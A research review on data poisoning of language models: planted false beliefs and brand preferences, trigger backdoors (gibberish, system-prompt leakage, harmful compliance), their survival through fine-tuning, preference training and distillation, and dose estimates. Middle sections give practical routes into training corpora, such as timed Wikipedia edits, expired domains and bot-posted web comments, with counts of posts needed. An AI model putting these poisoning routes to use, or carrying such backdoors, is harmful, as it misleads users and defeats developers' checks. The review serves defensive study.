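# Persistence of planted pretraining beliefs through post-training and distillation

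## What a planted belief is and which training stages it must pass

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on trillions of words, most of them copied from the public web, and nearly everything the model can state about the world comes from that text. Anyone who can publish on the web can therefore try to influence what a later model will state. Researchers call such attempts data poisoning. One possible result is a planted belief, which is a claim or preference that someone deliberately put into a model through its training data and that the model expresses to any user who raises the subject. "Belief" here is shorthand for what the model outputs and does not imply inner conviction.

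*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 0.1% of which came from a simulated attacker. The attacker's text consisted of invented dialogues in which an assistant gave slanted or false answers to comparison questions, including the false claim that California is larger than Texas. The researchers then turned the model into a chatbot using ordinary, clean training data. When they asked whether Texas has the greater area, the chatbot answered, "No, TX is slightly less than California in area," and gave figures of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. The actual areas are about 268,600 and 163,700 square miles.

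Developers often use a model's own knowledge as a check, so it matters whether a planted answer survives later training. A search-backed assistant may compare a retrieved page with what the model learned in training, and some systems have a second model check the first model's answer. Both checks depend on the page's author not having also written part of the training data. If the same party wrote both, a match between the page and the model's answer is not independent evidence that the claim is true.

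### Belief manipulation and backdoors

Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) defines a backdoor by malicious behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions, such as a trigger phrase in the prompt, and notes that standard evaluations can therefore miss it. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks, three of them backdoors in which a trigger in the prompt was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with a harmful request.

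The Texas claim needs no trigger, so it changes the model's behaviour for every user. An evaluator who asks the model to compare the two states will see the error at once, whereas an evaluator without the trigger could test a backdoored model for months and find nothing. Zhang and colleagues call planting such a claim belief manipulation, a term that covers both false facts and commercial preferences, such as recommending HP printers over Epson.

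This difference also means that a finding that backdoors survive some stage of training is weak evidence that beliefs survive it, and vice versa. Clean post-training data will almost never contain an attacker's secret trigger, so training on it rarely affects the backdoored behaviour directly. But the data may well contain questions about the subject of a planted belief, such as geography or printers.

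### From web page to assistant

The claim about Texas starts as text on a page and reaches a user only after several rounds of training, which all adjust the same parameters.

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computation. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training maximises as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right],$$

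where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for a text from the corpus and $x_t$ for its token number $t$. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A page on which "the larger state is" continues with "California" pushes probability toward California, and a page that continues with "Texas" pushes it back.

The attacker's page must first get into the corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each step of this process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 76% of the model's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules against spam, odd symbols, repetition and non-English text cut the initial 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality. The team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones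 up to seven times, so a false sentence on a high-scoring page can appear several times in the training data.

Midtraining comes next. It has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any intermediate phase between pretraining and post-training. It keeps the prediction objective but shifts the data toward mathematics, code and text formatted as instructions. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) reports that frontier models now include such a stage. Olmo 3's midtraining ran for 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from sources that the team lists as synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote the text. The model at the end of midtraining, before post-training makes it an assistant, is called the base model.

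Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts with the desired answers. The model still learns to predict tokens, but only those of the answer, given the prompt. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), SFT adds little raw capability and mostly shapes how the model responds. If that is right, learned claims, including the Texas claim, could pass through SFT largely intact, but this has to be measured.

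Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or a model has marked one answer as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference to limit drift in the rest of the behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains on answers that the model itself generates. A reward function scores each answer, and training maximises the expected score. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Passing those tests gives no direct signal about an unrelated planted belief, such as one about the size of Texas.

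The order of these stages varies between developers. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the developers trained five specialist copies with reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and finished with SFT. A survival rate measured after one recipe may not hold for another. Zhang and colleagues applied SFT and DPO to their poisoned models but not midtraining or reinforcement learning, so those models went through fewer stages than a current commercial model does.

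### Distillation and synthetic data

A planted belief can also enter a model that was never trained on the attacker's page, through distillation. In distillation, one model (the teacher) produces the training signal for another (the student). There are two main ways to do this.

In the first, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it, usually as SFT. Much of the data treated as human demonstrations is now made this way, and Singhal and colleagues describe SFT data as mostly synthetic. Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.3 million examples for Olmo 3's reasoning models, and other developers' models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. The team filtered out both answers that mentioned other model developers and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values", evidently because they expected students to pick up more than skills from their teachers.

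The other way uses the teacher's output probabilities. In the on-policy form, the student generates an answer and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a small model for personal devices whose developers placed this step between SFT and reinforcement learning. The version in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares teacher and student over the full vocabulary and needs no external reward. If a teacher gives "California" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.4, a single written answer contains only one of the two words, but the probabilities show how much weight the teacher gives each, as they would even if it nearly always wrote "Texas".

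Synthetic data extends the same problem to the earlier stages. The K2-Horizon developers generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining alone. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, 5.9 billion tokens came from Reddit posts and comments on academic subjects that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. A false remark about state areas in one of those threads could become a question with the wrong option marked correct, unless GPT-4o-mini fixed the error. The assistant produced by one pipeline thus writes training text for the next.

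### Measuring a planted belief

Sampled answers are an awkward measure, because they vary with the wording of the question and somebody has to judge each one. Zhang and colleagues compared probabilities instead. For every planted belief they prepared questions that the attacker's text had not used, each with two answers that differ only in which side they favour. One pair reads "Citroen offers better roadside assistance programs than Renault" and the same sentence with the names exchanged. The test counts as a success for the attacker if the model gives the planted version the higher probability. Over $N$ such tests a model $M$ scores

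$$S(M)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[P_M(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)>P_M(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the question, $y_i^{+}$ the answer that favours the attacker's side and $y_i^{-}$ its mirror image. The bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

A score of 55% means little alone. Clean models also lean one way or the other, because one brand is more famous or one word order more common. The effect of the poison is therefore the difference from a model of the same size that had the same training without the attacker's text:

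$$\Delta = S(\text{poisoned})-S(\text{clean}).$$

Retention compares this effect before and after post-training:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{after post-training}}}{\Delta_{\text{base model}}}.$$

Each $\Delta$ must be measured against a clean model from the same training stage, because post-training also changes the clean model's score. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report $\Delta$ before and after SFT. For their smallest model, it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4, a retention of 40%.

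The measure records only which answer is likelier, not by how much, so a slight preference counts the same as a near-certainty. Both answers may also be sentences the model would seldom write, in which case the score reflects a preference that no user would notice. Retention is a ratio, so when the effect in the base model is small, noise in either number can change it greatly. Calculating retention also requires a score for the base model, which Zhang and colleagues did not report for their belief attack. They gave sample outputs at that stage and numbers only after post-training.

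### Getting a claim into the corpus

In all of these experiments, the attacker already controls a share of the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways a real attacker could get that control. One uses datasets that are only lists of web addresses, whose contents each user downloads afresh. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. The researchers calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, for $60.

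The other way matters more for text. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles on a fixed schedule and copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a false edit shortly before a page is copied. Editors will probably revert the edit, but it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about half an hour, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. They estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They consider this estimate conservative, though it leaves out obstacles such as limits on the rate of edits. They poisoned nothing themselves and found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain method. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since adopted integrity checks.

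How much Wikipedia access is worth depends on the mix. Zhang and colleagues reckoned with a corpus that was 4.3% Wikipedia, which would give the attacker up to 0.27% of all the data. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens, and the same calculation yields about 0.003%. (Wikipedia does return in midtraining, where questions and answers generated from its passages make up 3% of the mix.)

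Graf and colleagues therefore turned to the ordinary web, and in particular to public comment sections. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that a comment which an attacker tries to place on a randomly chosen crawled page ends up in a finished training corpus. It multiplies three factors:

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013,\ \text{or } 0.13\%.$$

The first is the share of pages on which an attacker could comment. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4%. The second is the share of inserted comments that remain after software reduces the page to plain text. The third is the share of those that also pass Olmo 3's data filters, which is the product of three pass rates: 28.8% pass the general rules, 40.4% of those pass the language filter, and 47.1% of those pass the quality filter.

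To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues simulated the injection by replacing existing comments in saved copies of pages with their own question-and-answer texts, which averaged 37.5 words. They tested actual posting only on private installations of the blogging software WordPress, where automated comments went through without a login. The first factor is probably too high because it ignores moderators and bot protection. It also counts every page with comments, but a separate tally found forms open to people without an account on only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages. For an attacker limited to those pages, the figure would be closer to 0.03%, if they pass the filters at the same rate. Other developers' filters may also differ.

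In another respect, the 0.13% figure makes the attack look harder than it is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that about 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model. At 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 random pages. But most of those pages have no comment section, and a bot can skip them. About 4% of the comments that are posted reach the corpus, so roughly 6,300 successful posts would be enough. It is unclear whether 250 documents would also plant a belief, because the figure comes from tests of triggered behaviour.

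Some third-party text does not get this far. Graf and colleagues ran the same analysis on automated advertisements and found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the crawled pages, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

The 0.13% is a share of documents, but training experiments usually state the poison rate as a share of tokens. A 37.5-word comment is perhaps 50 tokens, while the average web document in Olmo 3's data pool has about 840. If 0.13% of documents each carried one such comment, the comments would make up roughly 0.008% of the tokens. That is less than a tenth of the rate behind the Texas answer, but close to 0.01%, the middle of the three rates at which Graf and colleagues trained their own models (the others were 0.001% and 0.1%).

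## How pretraining takes in a planted claim

Training on a planted sentence once changes a model only slightly. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the change step by step in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, up to ten times at intervals of 100 training steps. After each appearance, the probability of the correct words jumped, then fell as the model trained on other text. A model learns a fact when repeated appearances raise this probability faster than it falls between them.

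The fading is regular. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that remains $t$ steps after the last peak, then

$$R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

so the model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. On this curve the gain eventually reaches zero. If the next exposure comes only after that point, nothing accumulates, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest workable gap the learnability threshold. They extrapolated it from their curves, and they expect it to differ between kinds of facts.

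Exact copies of a passage produced larger initial gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two were about level. The difference in fading was modest, and for reworded test questions it had disappeared in the most fully trained model. Developers delete duplicates, which gives an attacker a more practical reason to paraphrase.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that wording and timing both affect what a model retains. The team trained models from scratch on web text with inserted biographies, book passages and test questions, some repeated up to 256 times. Given only a person's name, the larger model answered questions about that person correctly more often if it had seen many rewordings of the biography than if it had seen many exact copies. A model that saw the insertions only in the first quarter of training had not memorised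 them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter remembered more than one that saw them throughout.

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, examines how much the number of poisoned documents needs to increase with model size. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the number of tokens per parameter. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

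Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and treated a rise of 50 as the point where the damage becomes noticeable. 100 documents did not work, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though their roughly 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

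In a further experiment, to test persistence, the researchers taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family to switch from English to German at a trigger, then trained it on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate was nearly 100% at the start and fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but one mixture whose rate fell quickly at first had a higher success rate than another after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no general rule.

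All of these results concern backdoors. More clean data may weaken a backdoor indirectly, but because that data doesn't contain the trigger, none of it trains the model to respond to the trigger differently.

### Why a contested claim may need a larger dose

The claim that California is larger than Texas does have opponents in the corpus. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If the corpus has $D$ tokens, clean text states the truth $c$ times per token and the attacker adds $n$ false statements, then

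$$P(\text{false})=\frac{n}{n+cD},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{q}{1-q}\,cD$$

false statements are needed to reach a probability of $q$. The dose grows in proportion to the corpus. For a secret trigger $c$ is zero, and the attacker needs only enough repetitions for the model to learn the pattern at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer about the two states appears in clean text 2,000 times per 100 billion tokens. An attacker would need 2,000 false statements for even odds in a corpus of that size, but 118,000 in one as large as Olmo 3's. If about 4% of posted comments reach the corpus, the attacker would have to post roughly three million comments to place 118,000 statements, compared with about 6,300 to place 250 documents. Planting a preference between printer brands should take a number of comments somewhere in between, because reviews disagree and few pages state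 the exact opposite of the attacker's claim.

Real models might do better than reproduce frequencies if training favoured true statements over false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models and mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with the correct solution and once with an error. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the total probability it assigns to the correct and possible false solutions. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59%. When every error followed the same false rule, models gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on their size, and the small shortfall came mostly from the false solutions being shorter. With one other kind of single-rule error, models slightly favoured the correct solution. A planted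 claim resembles the consistent false rule because every copy gives the same wrong answer, so the training objective alone probably offers little protection against it.

Models may judge a claim partly by the text around it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that false statements cluster in news articles, with two event descriptions from the same article both being false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict text better if it tracks whether a page is reliable. This suggests that a false claim would be harder to discount on an otherwise accurate page.

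There is reason to expect the dose to grow even without competing text. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts the same number of times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Their 8-billion-parameter model memorized them less well from the larger corpus on nearly all tests. Many of the insertions, such as the made-up biographies, had no true version elsewhere to contradict them, so extra unrelated text was enough to weaken memorization.

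This seems to conflict with the 250-document result. One possible reason is that all the poisoned documents in that experiment taught the same association, between a trigger and gibberish, whereas each biography had its own facts. The attack also exceeded the success threshold by a wide margin, so the measure may have hidden some dilution. In the main runs, larger models were trained on larger corpora, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise text from fewer copies. Model size can't fully explain the result, though, since halving or doubling the clean data for the smaller models also made little difference.

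Neither rule covers every kind of poisoning. For random corruption, which plants no particular claim, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the loss of quality on clean text follows an approximate power law in the poisoned share of the data. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones could strengthen a planted persona, but only if the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. When plenty of true text contradicts a planted fact, it is safer to assume that the amount of poison needed grows with the corpus, but no experiment has measured how fast.

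### Changing the balance of true and false statements

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) directly varied the competition between true and false claims. They took finished Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining, as developers do to update a model. The new training text covered only 52 facts, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. Each passage gave either the true answer or one plausible false answer, in a style such as that of a news item, forum post or encyclopedia entry.

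The poison ratio in this study is the share of those passages that is false, not the false share of a whole web corpus. At 50%, there is one false passage for every true one. If a fact appears on only a handful of pages, an attacker could reach 50% by adding a handful of false ones. Those pages would make up a far smaller share of the corpus than any poison rate that Zhang and colleagues or Graf and colleagues tested.

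When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, the figure was still only 27–33%, presumably because the original pretraining had already taught the models the truth. At 90% and 100%, it was above 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but its results support that only at the upper end. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so false answers mostly replaced true ones.

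Preferences stayed level for long stretches and then flipped within a short span of training. When all the passages were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, or 100,000 tokens by the researchers' estimate. This is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that knowledge built up in small increments, because the flip rate records only which answer is ahead. The true answer can lose most of its lead before the flip rate changes.

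In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found such a hidden loss in a 0.5-billion-parameter model they had trained on false capitals. Among the facts that the test still counted as correct, the true capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability).

A language model computes its prediction in successive layers, and Churina and colleagues also checked which answer was ahead after each one. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the false answer typically overtook the true one in the last dozen. When this model was asked for the fastest animal after full poisoning, "cheetah" was ahead until about layer 28, where "tiger" overtook it. The switch came much earlier for some questions, including one at layer 9. Copying the internal state of an unpoisoned model into a single layer of the poisoned one restored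 the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This worked best in layers 29–36 of the 3-billion-parameter model and layers 19–24 of the 0.5-billion-parameter one, near the end of both. It worked less well when the preference for the false answer was stronger.

The models in this study trained on 52 facts for about 12,000 steps, which is far more concentrated training than an attacker could expect. The training also sharply lowered their scores on a test of common sense, and late in training some explanations of the false answers broke down into repeated phrases.

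### How recent statements outweigh older ones

In their main experiment, Tian and Rizoiu continued training eight models, with up to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin." With 1,000 statements per fact, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests. With 500, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

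These models had surely read that Paris is the capital of France many more than 1,000 times, so the frequency formula, which counts all text equally regardless of when it appears, would predict a much smaller effect. But the false statements came last and close together, and Wei and colleagues found that models remember late insertions best. The same number of false statements is therefore likely to have a larger effect in midtraining or a later update than scattered through the first months of pretraining.

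Further training on text that left out the affected countries did not remove the false capitals. In one set of runs, the number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the true statements suppressed these answers. Unrelated text therefore does little to remove a strongly learned claim, though it can remove a weakly learned one.

A model can pick up a false belief from a text without learning the exact claim. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts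 and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 accounts gave the figure of 183.

The researchers varied the number and the wording separately. After training on passages with the phrase "arrests for arson", the model made the arrest claim in more than half of its answers, even when the passages gave the correct figure of 24. It never made the claim after training on passages that referred to charges instead, whichever figure they gave. A test that searches for the planted number would therefore miss much of what the model learned.

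### Medical misinformation

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues generated 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours and put some of them into the Pile, a widely used training dataset, as Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* recounts. In one test they replaced a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took about 2,000 articles, and the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

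TechSpot reports a higher figure, with more than 7% of answers wrong at the same poison rate. This overstates the poison's effect because it includes errors that a clean model would also make. The poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles had not covered.

Standard tests did not reveal the damage. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, notes that scores on common language benchmarks stayed the same. NYU Langone, where the research took place, says that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones. Such benchmarks cover a broad range of knowledge, so a false claim about one vaccine is relevant to few of their questions.

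Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 to generate. They did not carry out this attack. They multiplied the 2,000 articles by 20 because the corpus is 20 times larger, which assumes that the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the corpus. If it depended on the absolute number of articles, as it did for the gibberish backdoor, 2,000 would be enough. Either number would cost little to generate, and getting the articles into the corpus would be harder than writing them.

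### Well-known and obscure subjects

The evidence is mixed on whether obscure subjects are easier targets for a planted claim. They should be if true text competes with the claim, because fewer pages state the truth. However, Churina and colleagues report that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or dated ones under the same exposure. Yet the question about the cheetah, a well-known subject, is on their list of the most reliable items in nearly every run. Their comparison cannot settle the question because it covers 52 facts and doesn't count how often each appears in ordinary web text.

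Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, linked facts from Wikipedia into a network, trained models on some of them and checked which others the models then got wrong. Earlier research had found that models struggle to learn rarely mentioned facts and easily lose them in later training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found, however, that among facts a model already knew, those about well-connected subjects were more likely to become wrong after an update to a neighbouring fact. Updates to such facts also spread errors more widely. A false claim about a famous subject could therefore make a model wrong about related facts too, even if the claim takes more text to establish.

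Neither study planted comparable false claims about famous and obscure subjects at equal doses, but the mechanism suggests that an attacker faces a trade-off. A few planted pages about an obscure subject can outnumber the accurate ones, though with so few exposures the model may forget the claim before seeing it again.

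## Measured survival through supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Two experiments have planted beliefs in models during pretraining and measured them again after clean post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that the beliefs persisted through SFT and DPO. Graf and colleagues found that SFT alone removed most of the effect, and that the larger models kept less of it than the smaller ones.

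### The first test through SFT and DPO

Zhang and colleagues released their study in October 2024 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2025. Earlier experiments on persistence had poisoned fine-tuning data, which developers often check by hand and keep private. Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned the pretraining corpus, which outsiders can reach more easily. They trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the original OLMo training run.

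The planted beliefs consisted of 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The researchers picked the favoured side at random for products and always picked the false side for facts, such as Europe being larger than Africa or Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each comparison, with one answer for each side. The researchers used 40 of these questions in the poison and held out ten for testing. The poison consisted of dialogues in the chat formats of five existing models. The researchers later used a different format for their own chatbots, since a real attacker would not know the target's format.

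SFT then used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations, and the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. DPO used the same two sources. After both stages, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did on the held-out questions about both products and facts.

The paper shows this increase only in a bar chart without printed values, and the chart's scale ends at 25 percentage points. If the scale fits the tallest bar, as is usual, the largest increase was above 20 points. The chart of raw scores ends at 80%, so even the most affected model preferred the other answer in at least about a fifth of the tests.

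Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training. A drop from 60 points to 20 and a drop from 21 to 20 would both meet this definition. Without belief scores for the base models, the researchers cannot tell these cases apart.

The 0.1% poison rate covers all the planted beliefs. The paper lists seven poisoning settings, which matches four poison rates for one of the backdoors plus one setting for each of the other three attacks, so all 100 comparisons seem to have shared one model at each size. Each comparison would then account for about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. If a dialogue averaged 50 tokens, that would be roughly 20,000 planted dialogues per comparison, with each of its 40 distinct dialogues appearing about 500 times.

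That number is large for a fact that clean text may rarely state as a direct comparison. The models were also weaker than fully trained ones. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the original OLMo model of that size. For both reasons, the planted facts probably met less resistance than they would in a commercial model.

The factual half of the test has a further problem. Every target was false, so a model could have scored well by learning to answer comparison questions wrongly in general, without learning anything about Africa or Everest. Testing the models on comparisons left out of the poison would show whether this happened, but the paper reports no such test. The product half does not have this problem because the favoured side was chosen at random, and the effect persisted there too.

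### The other attacks and the 0.001% threshold

The study's abstract also reports persistence at a poison rate of only 0.001%. This figure comes from the denial-of-service attack, in which a trigger makes the model write gibberish. Zhang and colleagues chose that attack because it was their most potent, and trained models at four poison rates from 0.1% down to 0.0001%. The effect was clear at 0.001% and above, and was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%.

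The researchers did not repeat this test for beliefs, so the threshold does not apply to beliefs. The threshold happens to equal the estimated share per comparison, but the models in the belief experiment also trained on 99 other comparisons in the same style, which may have helped them learn each one.

At the full poisoning rate of 0.1%, post-trained models wrote gibberish in up to 100% of their responses when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, their responses were no more garbled than those of clean models. The attack that extracts confidential instructions also persisted. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack.

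The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, produced no measurable rise in unsafe answers. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. They withdrew this explanation in the conference version because the models could not reliably produce the harmful behaviour even before safety training. A low score after post-training can therefore show that post-training removed a behaviour only if the base model scored higher.

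### Scores before and after SFT

Graf and colleagues measured survival through both stages, though with smaller models and fewer beliefs. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text from the Olmo 3 corpus, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned model had a single planted preference: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. All three come from Zhang and colleagues' list of products, so the experiment did not test factual errors.

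For each preference, the researchers wrote questions and answers by hand, used 40 of them as poison and tested the model on 20 others. They then applied SFT with the chat and safety portions of Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, but did not use DPO or reinforcement learning.

The table gives the poison's effect compared with a clean model, in percentage points averaged over the three preferences. The last column shows retention at the highest poison rate.

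| Model size | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.001% | After SFT, 0.01% | After SFT, 0.1% | Retention at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
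| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 | 14% |

The smallest model shows how the calculation works. Before SFT, the clean version preferred the attacker's brand with a score of 55.3%, and the version with 0.1% poison scored 73.9%, a difference of 18.6 points. After SFT the scores were 56.5% and 63.9%, a difference of 7.4 points. For the largest model, the difference fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. This gives

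$$\text{retention}_{65\text{M}}=\frac{7.4}{18.6}\approx 40\%,\qquad \text{retention}_{1.3\text{B}}=\frac{2.6}{19.0}\approx 14\%.$$

The choice of baseline matters most when the remaining effect is small. SFT lowered the clean 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 52.5% to 51.3%. Comparing the poisoned model after SFT (54.0%) with the clean model before SFT would give an effect of 1.5 points instead of 2.7, and a retention of only 8%.

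Retention also depends on the poison rate. At a rate of 0.001%, retention was between 60% and 66% in the three smallest models, but these ratios were calculated from base effects of only 3.0 to 6.5 points. In the two largest models, retention was 14% and 21%.

### How often each text was repeated

Forty short texts can supply 0.1% of a corpus only if they appear many times. Graf and colleagues trained a model with $N$ parameters on about $40N$ tokens. If $p$ is the poison rate and each of the 40 texts has about 50 tokens, then the number of repetitions of each text is

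$$r\approx\frac{p\times 40N}{40\times 50}=\frac{pN}{50}.$$

A rate of 0.1% gives about 1,300 repetitions for the smallest model and 26,000 for the largest. A rate of 0.001% gives 13 and 260.

The number of times each text is repeated predicts the effect in the base models better than the poison rate does. The 65-million-parameter model at a 0.01% poison rate had about 130 repetitions of each text and an effect of 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% had about 140 repetitions and an effect of 11.1 points. Across all 15 settings, the effect rises with the number of repetitions until about 1,300 and then stays between roughly 18 and 21 points.

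For brand preferences, the number of planted texts seems to matter more than their share of the corpus, as in the 250-document result for backdoors. The evidence is indirect because model size and corpus size grew together in this experiment, and larger models may need fewer repetitions. It also doesn't extend to well-known facts, which clean text contradicts far more often.

The plateau at about 74% is harder to explain, because a model trained on the same 40 texts 26,000 times might be expected to prefer Citroen in nearly every test. The model may have memorised the exact texts without applying the preference widely to new questions. The scoring method may also lower the scores.

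Real comments could be this repetitive and still reach a corpus, because each copy would be on a different page and the duplicate filter that Graf and colleagues used compares whole documents. That filter did not reduce the share of comments that survived. A developer who also removed repeated paragraphs would probably catch the copies.

### Whether the smallest effects exceed the noise

In the two largest models, the effects that remained after SFT were between 0.9 and 3.3 points. Graf and colleagues report no confidence intervals, significance tests or repeated training runs, so the paper gives no direct way to tell these effects from chance.

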